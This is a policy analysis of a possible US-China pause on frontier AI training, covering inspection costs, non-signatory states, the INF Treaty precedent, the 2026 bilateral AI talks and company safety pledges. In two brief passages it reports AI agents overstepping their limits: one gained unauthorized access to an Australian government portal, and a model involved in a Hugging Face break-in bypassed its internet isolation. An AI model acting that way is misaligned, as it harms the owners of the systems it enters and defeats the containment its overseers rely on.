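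Gan then asks whether both countries would accept the burden of inspections strict enough to deter a secret restart. In the main example, each country gets 2.5 if both comply and 1.0 if both race. A country that cheats gets 3.2 if it succeeds, and 1.0 if the other catches it in time and restarts too. Once the chance of being caught in time reaches 32 percent, a country can expect no more from cheating than from complying, because 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5.

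Inspectors must have that 32 percent chance of detection within the time the follower needs to catch up. As this time shrinks, they have to search harder, which takes more resources. Neither country will spend more on inspections than 1.5, the difference in payoff between complying and racing.

| Month of the pause | Time the follower needs to catch up | Cost of enough inspection, per country | What complying is worth after that cost |
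|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 1.01 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 | 0.70 |

The cost reaches 1.5 at month 18.9. After that, inspections could still deter cheating, but both countries would rather race than pay for them.

That date depends heavily on the assumptions. If inspections cost half as much, the agreement can last until month 31.8, and if they cost twice as much, it can't begin. If computing power doubles every three months, the agreement lasts only until month 10.9. The growth rates that Stanford HAI and Epoch AI report correspond to a doubling every seven to nine months, so the real date may come somewhat later than Gan's. It comes sooner when the rivals are more equal. A follower with as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months from the start,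 which is too little time for an agreement at the standard inspection cost.

The countries can gain time by also promising to do the same safety research and verifying that promise. In Gan's simulation, a 36-month pause that both countries keep leaves a 2.3 percent chance of catastrophe, and matched safety research lowers it to 1.6 percent. Gan applies the same proportional cut, about a third, to the 10 percent risk assumed in the inspection example. This raises the value of complying from 2.5 to 2.6 and moves the last workable date from month 18.9 to month 25.5.

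These risk figures are much less certain than their decimal places make them look. They start from the AI Futures Project's judgment that unrestrained development carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. They also assume that the first country to get safely through the dangerous stage ends the danger from the other country. Without that assumption, a two-year pause leaves a risk of 79 percent instead of 7 percent. Gan chose the payoffs and inspection costs as illustrations and does not offer month 18.9 as a forecast.

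The shrinking response time is a firmer result because it depends only on growing computing power and a fixed gap. It is a problem for the AI Futures Project's own plan, in which the United States and China pause for five years.

### Adding a third country

Gan models only two countries, so applying the results to third parties is an inference. The paper's closest case is a leader that halts alone while the follower races. If Arden and Belmark together are the leader and Corland is the follower, the pair can pause for 12 months before Corland overtakes them.

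In the simulation, a year-long pause lowers the chance of catastrophe from 80 percent to 29 percent if only the leading country pauses, and to 27 percent if both countries do. By analogy, an outsider that kept racing would remove little of the first year's benefit. It would do more harm by making it unsafe for the parties to continue for a second year, which lowers the risk to 7 percent when both countries pause.

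An outsider could also make the parties more likely to cheat each other. In Gan's example, much of the gain from complying is a half share of control over the future of AI. Suppose Arden and Belmark would still have 50 percent each if they raced, but only 40 percent each if they paused, because Corland would gain a share without overtaking either of them. By Gan's formulas, complying would then be worth 2.14 to each leader instead of 2.5, and adequate inspections would be too expensive from the first day.

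If Corland instead added 5 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe whatever the leaders did, the agreement could last nearly four months longer under the same formulas, because a successful cheat would have more to lose. The parties should therefore worry most about what their own pause gives outsiders.

Corland would be racing openly, so inspectors would have nothing to discover. Arden and Belmark could still threaten to restart if Corland came too close. Gan's example suggests this threat could have some deterrent effect. In it, a follower that overtakes a halted leader has nobody left to learn from, and its own research runs at only 13 percent of the leader's pace. The leader restarts at month 36 and still finishes first. Such an outsider might prefer to stop just short of the frontier.

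### Are outsiders too far behind to matter?

MIRI argues that a coalition controlling the supply of chips could keep outsiders from training advanced models in any reasonable time. It concedes that better algorithms could eventually cancel the coalition's advantage, but expects that a state with few chips would need many years to do this.

Most of the world's AI computing power is in the United States and China, the two countries that would sign. Epoch AI estimates that 72 percent of the computing power the industry has added since 2022 went to the United States and about 10 percent to China. In May 2025 the two countries had about 90 percent of the computing power in large AI clusters, and Epoch AI describes the roles of Germany, Japan and France as marginal. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites an index in which all fifty top-ranked AI models come from the United States and China.

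Some developers in third countries also aren't trying to lead. Canada's Cohere sells models that companies can run privately, and South Korea's Naver concentrates on the Korean market, according to Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026). But Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in June that Chinese and Japanese models had come closer to the most dangerous American ones faster than intelligence agencies expected.

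Even a small share of the world's chips can be enough for a large training run. Roughly 30,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips could perform 10^26 operations in about 100 days. Stanford HAI estimates the world's capacity at the equivalent of 17.1 million H100s. If 18 percent of that is outside the United States and China, other countries have the equivalent of about 3 million H100s, around a hundred times as many as the run would need.

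Those chips belong to many owners in many countries, and a laboratory also needs chips for experiments. But a ban on new sales would not stop a determined government from gathering 30,000 chips already in the country. MIRI therefore considers it vital that countries with very large numbers of chips join. Outsiders have so many chips, yet none of the top fifty models, which suggests that they have been held back more by a lack of money, skill and ambition than by a lack of hardware, though a pause by the leaders could make them more ambitious.

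Chip control looks stronger for stopping outsiders from growing further. China has tried hard to replace foreign chips, yet Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Without foreign memory chips, the share could be around 1 percent by 2028. A smaller country would presumably do worse. But the United States and China would still need Taiwan and the other key suppliers to cooperate.

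Smuggling is another weakness. By Epoch AI's median estimate, smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total. Smuggling one-twentieth as many would be enough for the training run described above.

In Gan's simulation, keeping the leaders' methods secret delays a follower more than slowing its growth in computing power does. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity raises the catch-up time from 12 months to 13.3, and halving the rate at which it learns from the leader raises it to 14.9. One way to learn from a leader is distillation, which means training a model on a better model's outputs. A crackdown on distillation, together with chip controls, could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind their competitors, according to *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed,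 2026).

MIRI's argument is therefore more convincing about outsiders that want to go far beyond the frontier than about those that only need to reach it. A capable country that started from published weights might plausibly reach a paused frontier in one to three years. This range is an untested judgment based on the lags and efficiency gains above.

International law lets a state leave a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances, under strict conditions. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) thinks a likely example of such a change would be a non-signatory with a realistic chance of developing more advanced AI than the signatories.

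Finke also recommends a clause that lets a party withdraw in extraordinary circumstances after four months' notice. The fastest-built leading AI data center so far took about four months, so a longer notice period could let the outsider get ahead. The clause may make governments more willing to sign, but one alarming report from abroad could then end the limit within months.

### The INF Treaty

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 had a similar clause, with six months' notice. Under the treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up all their land-based missiles, nuclear or conventional, with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. China was not a party and built a large force of such missiles. In 2017 Admiral Harry Harris, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, told Congress that about 95 percent of China's missile force would violate the treaty if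 China belonged to it.

Russia, which took over the Soviet Union's obligations, had complained about non-members earlier. In 2007 President Vladimir Putin said that Russia would find it difficult to stay in the treaty while countries near its borders developed the kinds of missiles it had given up. That October, Russia and the United States jointly called for talks on a worldwide version, but no other country adopted the ban.

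In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a cruise missile banned by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, and later of deploying it. Russia denied this and made accusations of its own. In October 2018 President Donald Trump announced that the United States would leave the treaty, mentioning China as well as Russia. The United States gave formal notice in February 2019, on the grounds that Russia had violated the treaty, and withdrew on August 2.

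The timing suggests that Russia mattered more. The United States had stayed in the treaty for many years while China built missiles, and after 2014 it spent more than four years trying to bring Russia back into compliance. Its NATO allies supported the withdrawal and held Russia solely responsible. They would have been much harder to persuade if the only complaint had been missiles in Asia.

China helps explain why Washington left the treaty instead of staying in and punishing Russia. If only Europe had been at stake, leaving would have been a poor remedy, because it freed Russia to deploy the missile openly. But it also freed the United States to build missiles for use against China. The day after the treaty ended, US Defense Secretary Mark Esper said he wanted to place new missiles in Asia, preferably within months. In 2024 the US Army took a launcher for such missiles to the Philippines.

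China's missiles alone would probably not have ended the treaty in 2019, and Russian cheating alone might have led to a longer dispute. China's buildup made the treaty less valuable to the United States, so it had less reason to tolerate Russian violations. The extension of Gan's model produces the same effect when Corland gains from the leaders' pause.

An AI limit could be more fragile than the INF Treaty. The treaty allowed missiles on ships and aircraft, so the United States could respond to China's buildup without violating it. Laboratories under a training limit might have no permitted substitute for a more capable model. Unlike a missile, such a model can also speed up research on its successor. But outsiders might be easier to bring into an AI limit. China was a great power that could safely refuse to join the INF Treaty, while a US-China limit would leave out mostly weaker states,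 many of which depend on the United States or China for chips, trade or defense.

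## How have other states responded to the US-China AI talks?

By early December 2026, the United States and China had agreed to discuss the risks of AI, to warn each other about serious incidents, and to keep humans in control of some military decisions. Neither had promised the other that it would limit or delay its models. Other states therefore had few commitments to copy and almost no restraint to exploit. Most of what they have done about AI began before the 2026 talks.

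### From Geneva to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials held their first government dialogue on AI in Geneva on May 14, 2024. It produced no major agreement, and Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* likens it to "setting up the table". That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Politico, cited in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), called this an agreement, though it came without a treaty, inspections or penalties.

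The official dialogue then lapsed for more than two years, as Xiao (2026) notes with some surprise in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*.

The official accounts include no AI safety pact, although some news aggregators have reported that Donald Trump and Xi signed one in Beijing in May 2026. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) lists an order for 200 Boeing aircraft, at least $17 billion a year in farm purchases and renewed access for more than 400 American beef facilities, but it does not mention AI. The White House would be unlikely to list beef facilities and leave out a signed AI agreement. Two days after the White House release, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson said that the leaders had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI between the two governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental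 dialogue on AI* (2026).

The plan took four months to produce a result. In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that officials would meet before Xi's visit to Washington on September 24. According to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent used the meetings on the weekend before the visit to press for a channel for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents. The White House announced the channel late on September 25, together with a continuing dialogue that was to meet again by November.

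China's State Council confirmed both the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which are almost identical except that the American one calls AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name. The White House said both sides had agreed to use that name, but the Chinese statement kept "AI". This suggests that the governments coordinated separate statements rather than signing a common text. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, also say the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries.

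The governments have said little about how the incident channel will work. Berkowitz noted in September that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) added that the governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

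Bessent said on November 10 that the two countries expected to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The leaders' meeting in Shenzhen the following week was supposed to advance the dialogue. Neither government appears to have published an account of a dialogue session since then.

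The day after Trump and Xi met on November 19, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him using two standards in one sentence, "any military decisions" and "major military actions". The second would let both militaries automate smaller operations.

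The Chinese account is even vaguer. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) says Xi called on the two countries to guard against AI risks and keep the technology under human control, but it reports no agreement on military AI. More than a week later, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. The Shenzhen understanding is therefore weaker evidence of a shared commitment than the incident channel, which both governments announced.

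### What did each side give up?

None of these promises required a large concession. The assessments in the table are inferences from the public statements and assume that both countries comply.

| Promise | What each country gave up | What outsiders could exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear launch (2024) | An option that neither was known to want | Almost nothing |
| Government dialogue (2026) | Officials' time and perhaps some knowledge of testing methods | Any methods the two countries publish |
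| Incident channel (2026) | Secrecy about some failures | Nothing, though they may miss the warnings |
| Human involvement in military decisions (2026) | Possibly some speed in combat | A faster military response, if they automate |

A country outside the talks can free ride on the incident channel only in a very weak sense. If an American warning helps China stop a runaway AI agent, people in Brazil may be safer too. But the two countries lose no sales or research time by sending warnings, so the warnings don't help Brazilian laboratories catch up.

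The Shenzhen understanding gives other states a little more to exploit. An army that lets weapons choose and attack targets without approval might react faster than an American or Chinese unit waiting for a person to decide. How much faster depends on which of Bessent's two standards applies. The advantage would matter mainly to a state that expected to fight the United States or China.

A limit on training would be a much larger concession, and neither government is close to making one. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times. In ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), Sarah Kreps of Cornell University said that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but value AI so highly in their rivalry that aggressive joint action is very difficult.

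American measures against China have probably affected third parties more than the safety promises have. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centers where Chinese customers rent computing power. Some owners of those data centers could lose business, and their governments had no part in the talks.

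Few policies in other states count as responses to the talks, because a response has to come after the talks and relate to what they covered.

### The nuclear pledge

The Lima pledge was partly a case of an existing norm spreading to China. The United States, Britain and France had told a 2022 review conference of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that they would keep humans in control of decisions on using nuclear weapons. In May 2024 an American official publicly urged China and Russia to make the same commitment, and China accepted it six months later.

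Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea do not appear to have made a pledge equivalent to the one in Lima to keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions. Scripps News' *Trump, Xi and Putin announce agreements after historic meeting in China* (2026) reports that Trump, Xi and President Vladimir Putin announced agreements on energy and nuclear risks on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. It is not clear that the agreements deal with AI, but if Russia made the Lima pledge there, the pledge would have spread to the country with the largest nuclear arsenal.

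States without nuclear weapons have tried to turn the principle into a general rule through the United Nations. In late 2025 the General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of using AI in nuclear command and control. More than 110 states voted for it. Russia and the United States voted against it, although the United States had addressed the same danger with China a year earlier.

One explanation is the change of president, since Biden made the Lima pledge and Trump was in office for the vote. Another is that governments may accept a promise they worded themselves but resist one that more than a hundred other states want to supervise. The vote shows that a country can support a norm in a bilateral pledge without supporting it in a multilateral text. It does not show that Washington had abandoned human control, because a government can object to a resolution's wording or to the forum.

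Broader rules on military AI have met the same resistance. In February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries at a summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain, endorsed a declaration on responsible use, but the United States and China did not. So when Bessent announced the Shenzhen understanding nine months later, those 35 countries had already accepted broader principles than the two powers had.

The two governments have helped each other's AI proposals gain wider support before. In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, with Chinese support. In July it adopted a Chinese resolution on helping developing countries build AI capacity, with American support. Both passed without a vote. Neither resolution was binding, which made agreement easier, but they suggest that a text backed by both powers can quickly gain the support of nearly every other state.

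The United States has since turned against that route. In February 2026 it was one of only two governments to vote against appointing the members of a UN scientific panel on AI, while 117 voted in favor. At the Shenzhen summit, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). In 1947, by contrast, the United States was the strongest supporter of applying bilateral tariff cuts to everyone. This suggests that an AI deal is less likely to extend to other countries while one of its two parties objects to general rules.

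### Who gets the warning?

In June 2026, an AI agent from the American company OpenAI gained unauthorized access to an Australian government portal, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*. Under the arrangement announced in September, the United States might warn China about a serious incident like this, but nothing in the public statements would require it to warn Australia.

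Australia has other ways to learn of such an incident because it is an American ally and shares intelligence with Washington. Countries such as Indonesia and Brazil have fewer. The US-China channel does not make these countries worse off, but they would have an obvious reason to want warnings of their own.

Including other states would also bring the two governments more warnings. The main drawback would be less secrecy. A government might hesitate to admit that one of its companies had lost control of a model if the news would reach twenty governments, any of which might leak it.

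Other countries slowly copied earlier US-Soviet crisis channels. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. France opened its own link with Moscow in 1966, and Britain followed in 1967. The two superpowers agreed in 1971 to notify each other of accidents that might cause a nuclear explosion. France reached a similar agreement with the Soviet Union in 1976, and Britain did so in 1977.

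Governments agreed to a general duty to warn each other of nuclear accidents only after Chernobyl. The Soviet government was slow to tell its neighbors when a reactor exploded there in April 1986, and five months later governments adopted a convention requiring early notice of accidents whose effects could cross borders. If AI followed this course, a few capable states would first set up their own channels with Washington or Beijing, and a general system would come only after an accident serious enough to frighten everyone.

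Separate channels become unwieldy as more countries want them. Twenty states would need 190 channels to connect every pair, but only 20 links to a common center. Just before the September summit, OpenAI made a broader proposal in a statement quoted by ABC News, calling for operators of critical infrastructure and "governments worldwide to establish secure channels of communication" about threats and vulnerabilities.

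No third government appears to have asked to join the US-China channel or adopted its terms. Either would be hard for now because the two countries have not said publicly what counts as an incident, how quickly they must report one, or which officials would receive the report.

The two bureaucracies may take a long time to settle these details. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries, where the people who know most about testing AI models often lack political or regulatory power and those with power often lack the expertise. It names nine or more American bodies that could contribute, including the Treasury, the State Department and the National Security Agency. A third country that wanted to take part would have to work out which of them to approach.

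### Chips, partnerships and rival groups

Both powers have been gathering partners since before the current talks. In December 2025 the US State Department launched Pax Silica, a declaration on securing supplies of minerals, chips and computing infrastructure. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel were among the early signers. Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India joined in the first two months of 2026.

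Those three joined at least two months before Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to hold a dialogue, so they could not have been reacting to it. Their decisions fit Baldwin's domino theory, in which a growing group puts outsiders at a greater disadvantage. They may also have had other reasons, such as attracting American investment or buying more advanced chips. Pax Silica's growth is evidence that supply agreements can spread, but it is not evidence that safety commitments can, because the agreement does not cover testing AI models or limiting their training.

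China's alternative also predates the talks. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organization, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. Beijing presented it as a way to give developing countries a voice in setting rules and a share of the technology. A year later, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, according to Asia Times (2026).

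Chinese state media and commentators cited by Asia Times said that these partnerships frightened Washington into seeking the September talks. But China announced them on July 17, two months after the two leaders had agreed to a dialogue, so the partnerships can't explain the original decision. They might still have made American officials more eager to hold the dialogue.

G7 leaders discussed "trusted partner" access in June 2026, as Washington was cutting off foreign access to Anthropic's newest models. As far as public reports show, no US promise to China played a part in the discussion.

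These groups could still affect how a future US-China limit spreads. The US and China can each withhold chips, models, investment or technical help that their partners want. Each might make access to these conditional on complying with the limit, which could then reach many countries through two separate sets of bargains, without a world treaty. This is an inference, and it requires both powers to use for safety the influence they now use to compete with each other.

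The groups could also make such a limit harder to extend. Pax Silica is meant to reduce its members' dependence on suppliers they don't trust, in practice mainly China. A partner that invested in chip factories on that basis might object if Washington asked it to help enforce a deal with Beijing.

### Were the middle powers responding at all?

National AI programs outside the United States and China could become a source of free riding if the leaders ever slowed down. The largest of them were under way before the Beijing summit:

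| Program | When the government launched or announced it | Size or aim |
|---|---|---|
| IndiaAI Mission | March 2024 | About $1.25 billion for computing power, models and training |
| Canada's AI computing plan | April 2024 | C$2 billion |
| European Union's AI "gigafactories" | February 2025 | €20 billion for very large computing centers |
| South Korea's national model project | August 2025 | Support for five teams building Korean models |

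These governments wanted domestic industries and less dependence on foreign suppliers. They could not have been exploiting a US-China limit, since none existed. Their spending is also small compared with that of the largest American companies. Washington's decision to cut off Anthropic's models in June 2026 gave them another reason to continue.

A government that builds its own data centers because it fears losing access to American models would do so whether or not the United States and China restrained themselves, so this hedging is not free riding. But once the government has the chips and engineers, it has more to gain from continuing to train models if the two leaders stop, so hedging today could produce more capable free riders later.

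Several middle powers have also accepted stricter obligations than those the United States and China have exchanged. Since August 2025, the European Union has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models, presumed to include any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, to assess serious risks and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. These rules apply to American and Chinese companies that offer such models in Europe, so the EU can learn about some incidents without joining the US-China channel.

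South Korea's AI law took effect in January 2026. It requires developers of models trained with at least 10^26 operations to identify and reduce risks throughout a model's life. That threshold is ten times the European one, so fewer models reach it. Japan passed a lighter law in May 2025 that promotes AI and lets the government investigate harms and give advice, but sets no fines.

The European and Korean laws are partial evidence against the view that outsiders free ride. The EU and South Korea adopted binding rules while the United States and China were still arranging talks, and people in the United States and China may benefit if those rules make companies more careful. However, few European companies train models large enough to face the strictest EU duties, so much of the cost falls on American firms and Europe's own industry gives up relatively little.

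All three laws predate the talks, so none is a response to them, but they could influence the talks by providing terms for the US and China to adopt. The EU's definition of a serious incident, for example, already covers harm to people's health and disruption of critical infrastructure. American and Chinese negotiators could borrow from it instead of writing their own, and companies operating in Europe would then have one less definition to learn.

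### Should two countries take the lead?

Supporters of letting the United States and China lead point out that the two countries have nearly all the most capable models and most of the computing power. An agreement that left out either one would do little to restrain the development of the most advanced AI, even if fifty other countries joined. Two governments can also agree faster than fifty, and they can discuss failures that neither would describe in a large meeting.

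China's Foreign Ministry said in May that China and the United States, as leading AI powers, needed to work together on governing AI for the benefit of the international community. Xiao, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, called the decision to start a dialogue significant and argued for practical cooperation alongside competition. The Associated Press quoted Wang Zichen, of the Center for China and Globalization, as saying that the emphasis on working-level talks and crisis mechanisms suggested an effort to make stability between the two countries more durable. In the United States, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that stricter regulation of frontier AI would require cooperation with China, while warning against letting China become dominant.

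None of them speaks for a third country. Xi claimed in Shenzhen that the international community had welcomed the new footing of US-China relations, but his account of China's own diplomacy is poor evidence of what other countries think.

Leaders outside the two countries had voiced fears of exclusion months before the dialogue began. At Davos in January 2026, Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney said his country was working with like-minded democracies on AI so that it would not have to choose between "hegemons and hyperscalers", meaning dominant states and giant cloud companies. He also warned middle powers that if they were not at the table, they would be on the menu. In New Delhi the next month, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said a handful of countries could not be allowed to decide the future of AI.

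The fear that a deal between two powers will harm outsiders has a basis in trade, where the GATT's members needed rules to protect countries absent from a negotiation. The AI talks have no such rules. The talks have done outsiders little harm so far because the US and China have agreed on so little. If they covered access to chips or which countries may train the most capable models, outsiders would have much more reason to object.

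Other states may find it easier to take part in the talks on testing. In November 2024 the United States founded a network of government AI safety institutes with Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia, France, Kenya and the European Commission. China is not a member. If the US-China dialogue produced a testing method that both governments trusted, American officials could share it with the other institutes, which could offer their own methods in return. Several of these countries have experienced testers, which would give the United States and China a practical reason to involve them.

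## Do agreements between AI companies and governments reach the companies that stay out?

Governments have had more success getting safety promises from AI companies than from one another. A rival company that hasn't made these promises can copy them, ignore them, or take customers from the companies that keep them, unless a law binds it too.

### Who promised what, 2023 to 2026

| Date | Agreement | Signers | Main promise | Some who were outside at the time |
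|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | White House commitments | 7 companies, 16 by July 2024 | Test models before release and protect their weights | xAI, Mistral, Chinese companies |
| May 2024 | Seoul commitments | 16 companies, later 20 | Define intolerable risks and hold back models that exceed them | DeepSeek, Alibaba, Apple |
| August 2024 | US testing agreements | OpenAI and Anthropic | Give government testers access to new models | Google, Meta, xAI |
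| December 2024 | Chinese industry commitments | 17 Chinese companies | Test models, secure data and systems | Foreign companies |
| July 2025 | EU code of practice | About two dozen companies | Assess and reduce serious risks, report incidents | Meta; xAI signed in part |
| August 2026 | US voluntary framework | Not public | Up to 30 days' access to closed models before release | Open-weight and Chinese developers |
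| September 2026 | White House accord | 6 companies | Internal controls, outside audits, board oversight | Microsoft, Amazon, foreign companies |

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were the first to sign the White House's voluntary AI commitments in 2023. Eight more companies, including IBM, Nvidia and Cohere, joined that September, and Apple joined the following summer. The later signers accepted essentially the same eight commitments and, unlike countries entering the WTO, didn't have to make extra concessions for joining late. But few trained models near the frontier, so most gave up little by signing.

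The companies that signed at the Seoul summit in May 2024 accepted a stricter duty. Each promised to publish a framework defining which risks it considered intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that level. The idea came from the companies. Anthropic had published such a policy in September 2023, OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind did so a few days before the summit. This is the clearest case of voluntary spread in the sequence, because one company's practice became a promise by 16 within eight months. The 16 included Mistral in France, Samsung in South Korea, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu in China.

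The agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic signed in August 2024 came closest to a two-party deal. In 2023 the companies had promised in general terms to let outsiders test their models. Under the new agreements, the US AI Safety Institute (since renamed CAISI) would get major new models before and after release. The institute and its British counterpart tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release later that year.

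In December 2024, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and a dozen other Chinese companies signed commitments drawn up by an industry alliance with government backing. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment noted the following month that these shared much with the Seoul text, such as testing by dedicated teams. But they left out the central Seoul promise, to set a limit on risk and hold back any model that exceeded it. It is also hard to tell how much the companies were copying, because Chinese regulators had required security assessments of public chatbots since 2023, which gave the companies reasons at home to promise much of this.

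The European Union's code of practice works differently because it is backed by a law, the AI Act. Companies that sign can use the code to show that they meet their duties under the act. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the act. Elon Musk's xAI signed the chapter on safety and security but not the ones on transparency and copyright, and no major Chinese developer was on the first list of signers. The act still covered all of them. Companies that do not sign must show in other ways that they comply, and the European Commission offered signers less paperwork and more legal certainty. The code reached outsiders more effectively than any other agreement in the table, though mostly because of the law.

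US President Donald Trump revoked his predecessor's order on AI testing in January 2025, but returned to the subject once models had become good at breaking into computer systems. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), Trump was due to sign a new order on May 21, 2026, but rejected the draft hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns, and signed a reduced version on June 2.

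Under the June order, the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency use classified tests of a model's hacking ability to decide whether it is a "covered frontier model" (McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*). Developers of such models may then give the government access for up to 30 days before release. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* stresses that the order disclaims any power to license AI models or require approval for them, but Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) suggests that stronger federal oversight could grow out of it.

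Officials finished the detailed framework by early August. In *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, 高 (2026) reported for the Chinese business news service Yicai that more than a dozen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft, went to the White House on August 4 to review it. The White House had still not published it on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Companies that did not attend can't adopt terms they have never seen, so the secrecy hinders the framework's spread.

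In a public accord on September 29, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia agreed that frontier developers should have internal controls, a team that checks those controls, an outside auditor and an independent board committee (Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord creates no regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, notes that several of the practices were already in place at the six companies.

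Testing is the only duty that nearly all these agreements share. The Seoul text also includes a promise to hold back a dangerous model, but later agreements have included it much less often. Meta, which would not sign the European code, signed the American accord, and xAI signed the whole accord. This fits the pattern in climate treaties, where agreements with weak obligations attract members more easily than those with strong ones. Meta and xAI may also have found it harder to refuse an American president than the European Commission.

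### Did the companies keep their promises?

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored the 16 signers of the 2023 commitments on what they had publicly disclosed about each promise. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, but the average was a little over 50 percent. Eleven of the 16 scored zero on protecting model weights. The original seven signers scored much higher on average than the eight that joined in September.

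These scores measure disclosure, which is not quite the same as compliance. A company might guard its weights carefully without saying how. Some of the later signers also had less to report, because they mainly built products on other companies' models. Even so, rivals have little reason to believe or match a promise that outsiders can't check.

The Seoul promise was easier to check, since each company had to publish a framework by February 2025. That March, the evaluator METR counted 12 of the 20 signers with published frameworks. Google had published one, but it released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025, weeks before a safety report on it. That August, 60 British lawmakers accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google said it was honoring them.

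Companies' safety grades give no sign that signing an agreement alone changes much. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI regulation, grades companies on their overall safety practices in its *AI Safety Index*. In the summer 2025 edition, Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+. Meta, which had signed in both Washington and Seoul, got a D. Zhipu, which had signed in Seoul, and DeepSeek, which had not, both failed. The comparison is rough, partly because Chinese companies publish less about safety and the graders relied heavily on published material.

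It is too early to judge compliance with the 2026 accord, but the promised controls can fail even when a company has them in place. According to Deutscher, OpenAI disclosed that the model behind the July break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, had bypassed a mechanism meant to isolate it from the internet.

Some of these promises have since become law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state. It covers companies that train models with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Large developers that signed nothing in Seoul must therefore publish a framework too, and those that did sign can now be fined for ignoring theirs.

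OpenAI wants to extend this process. Its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, has proposed that states such as California, New York and Illinois pass similar laws first and that Congress then adopt the common standard nationally, 高 reports. Anthropic opposes replacing state laws unless the federal law is at least as strong. The two companies disagree about whether states should be able to set stricter rules than the national one, but either kind of national law would bind companies that have so far promised nothing.

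### Who gains by staying outside?

The 2026 framework doesn't cover open-weight models or restrict them after release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*. This exempts some American companies as well as Chinese ones. It also leaves the US government without a pre-release test for models that nobody can recall once they are released.

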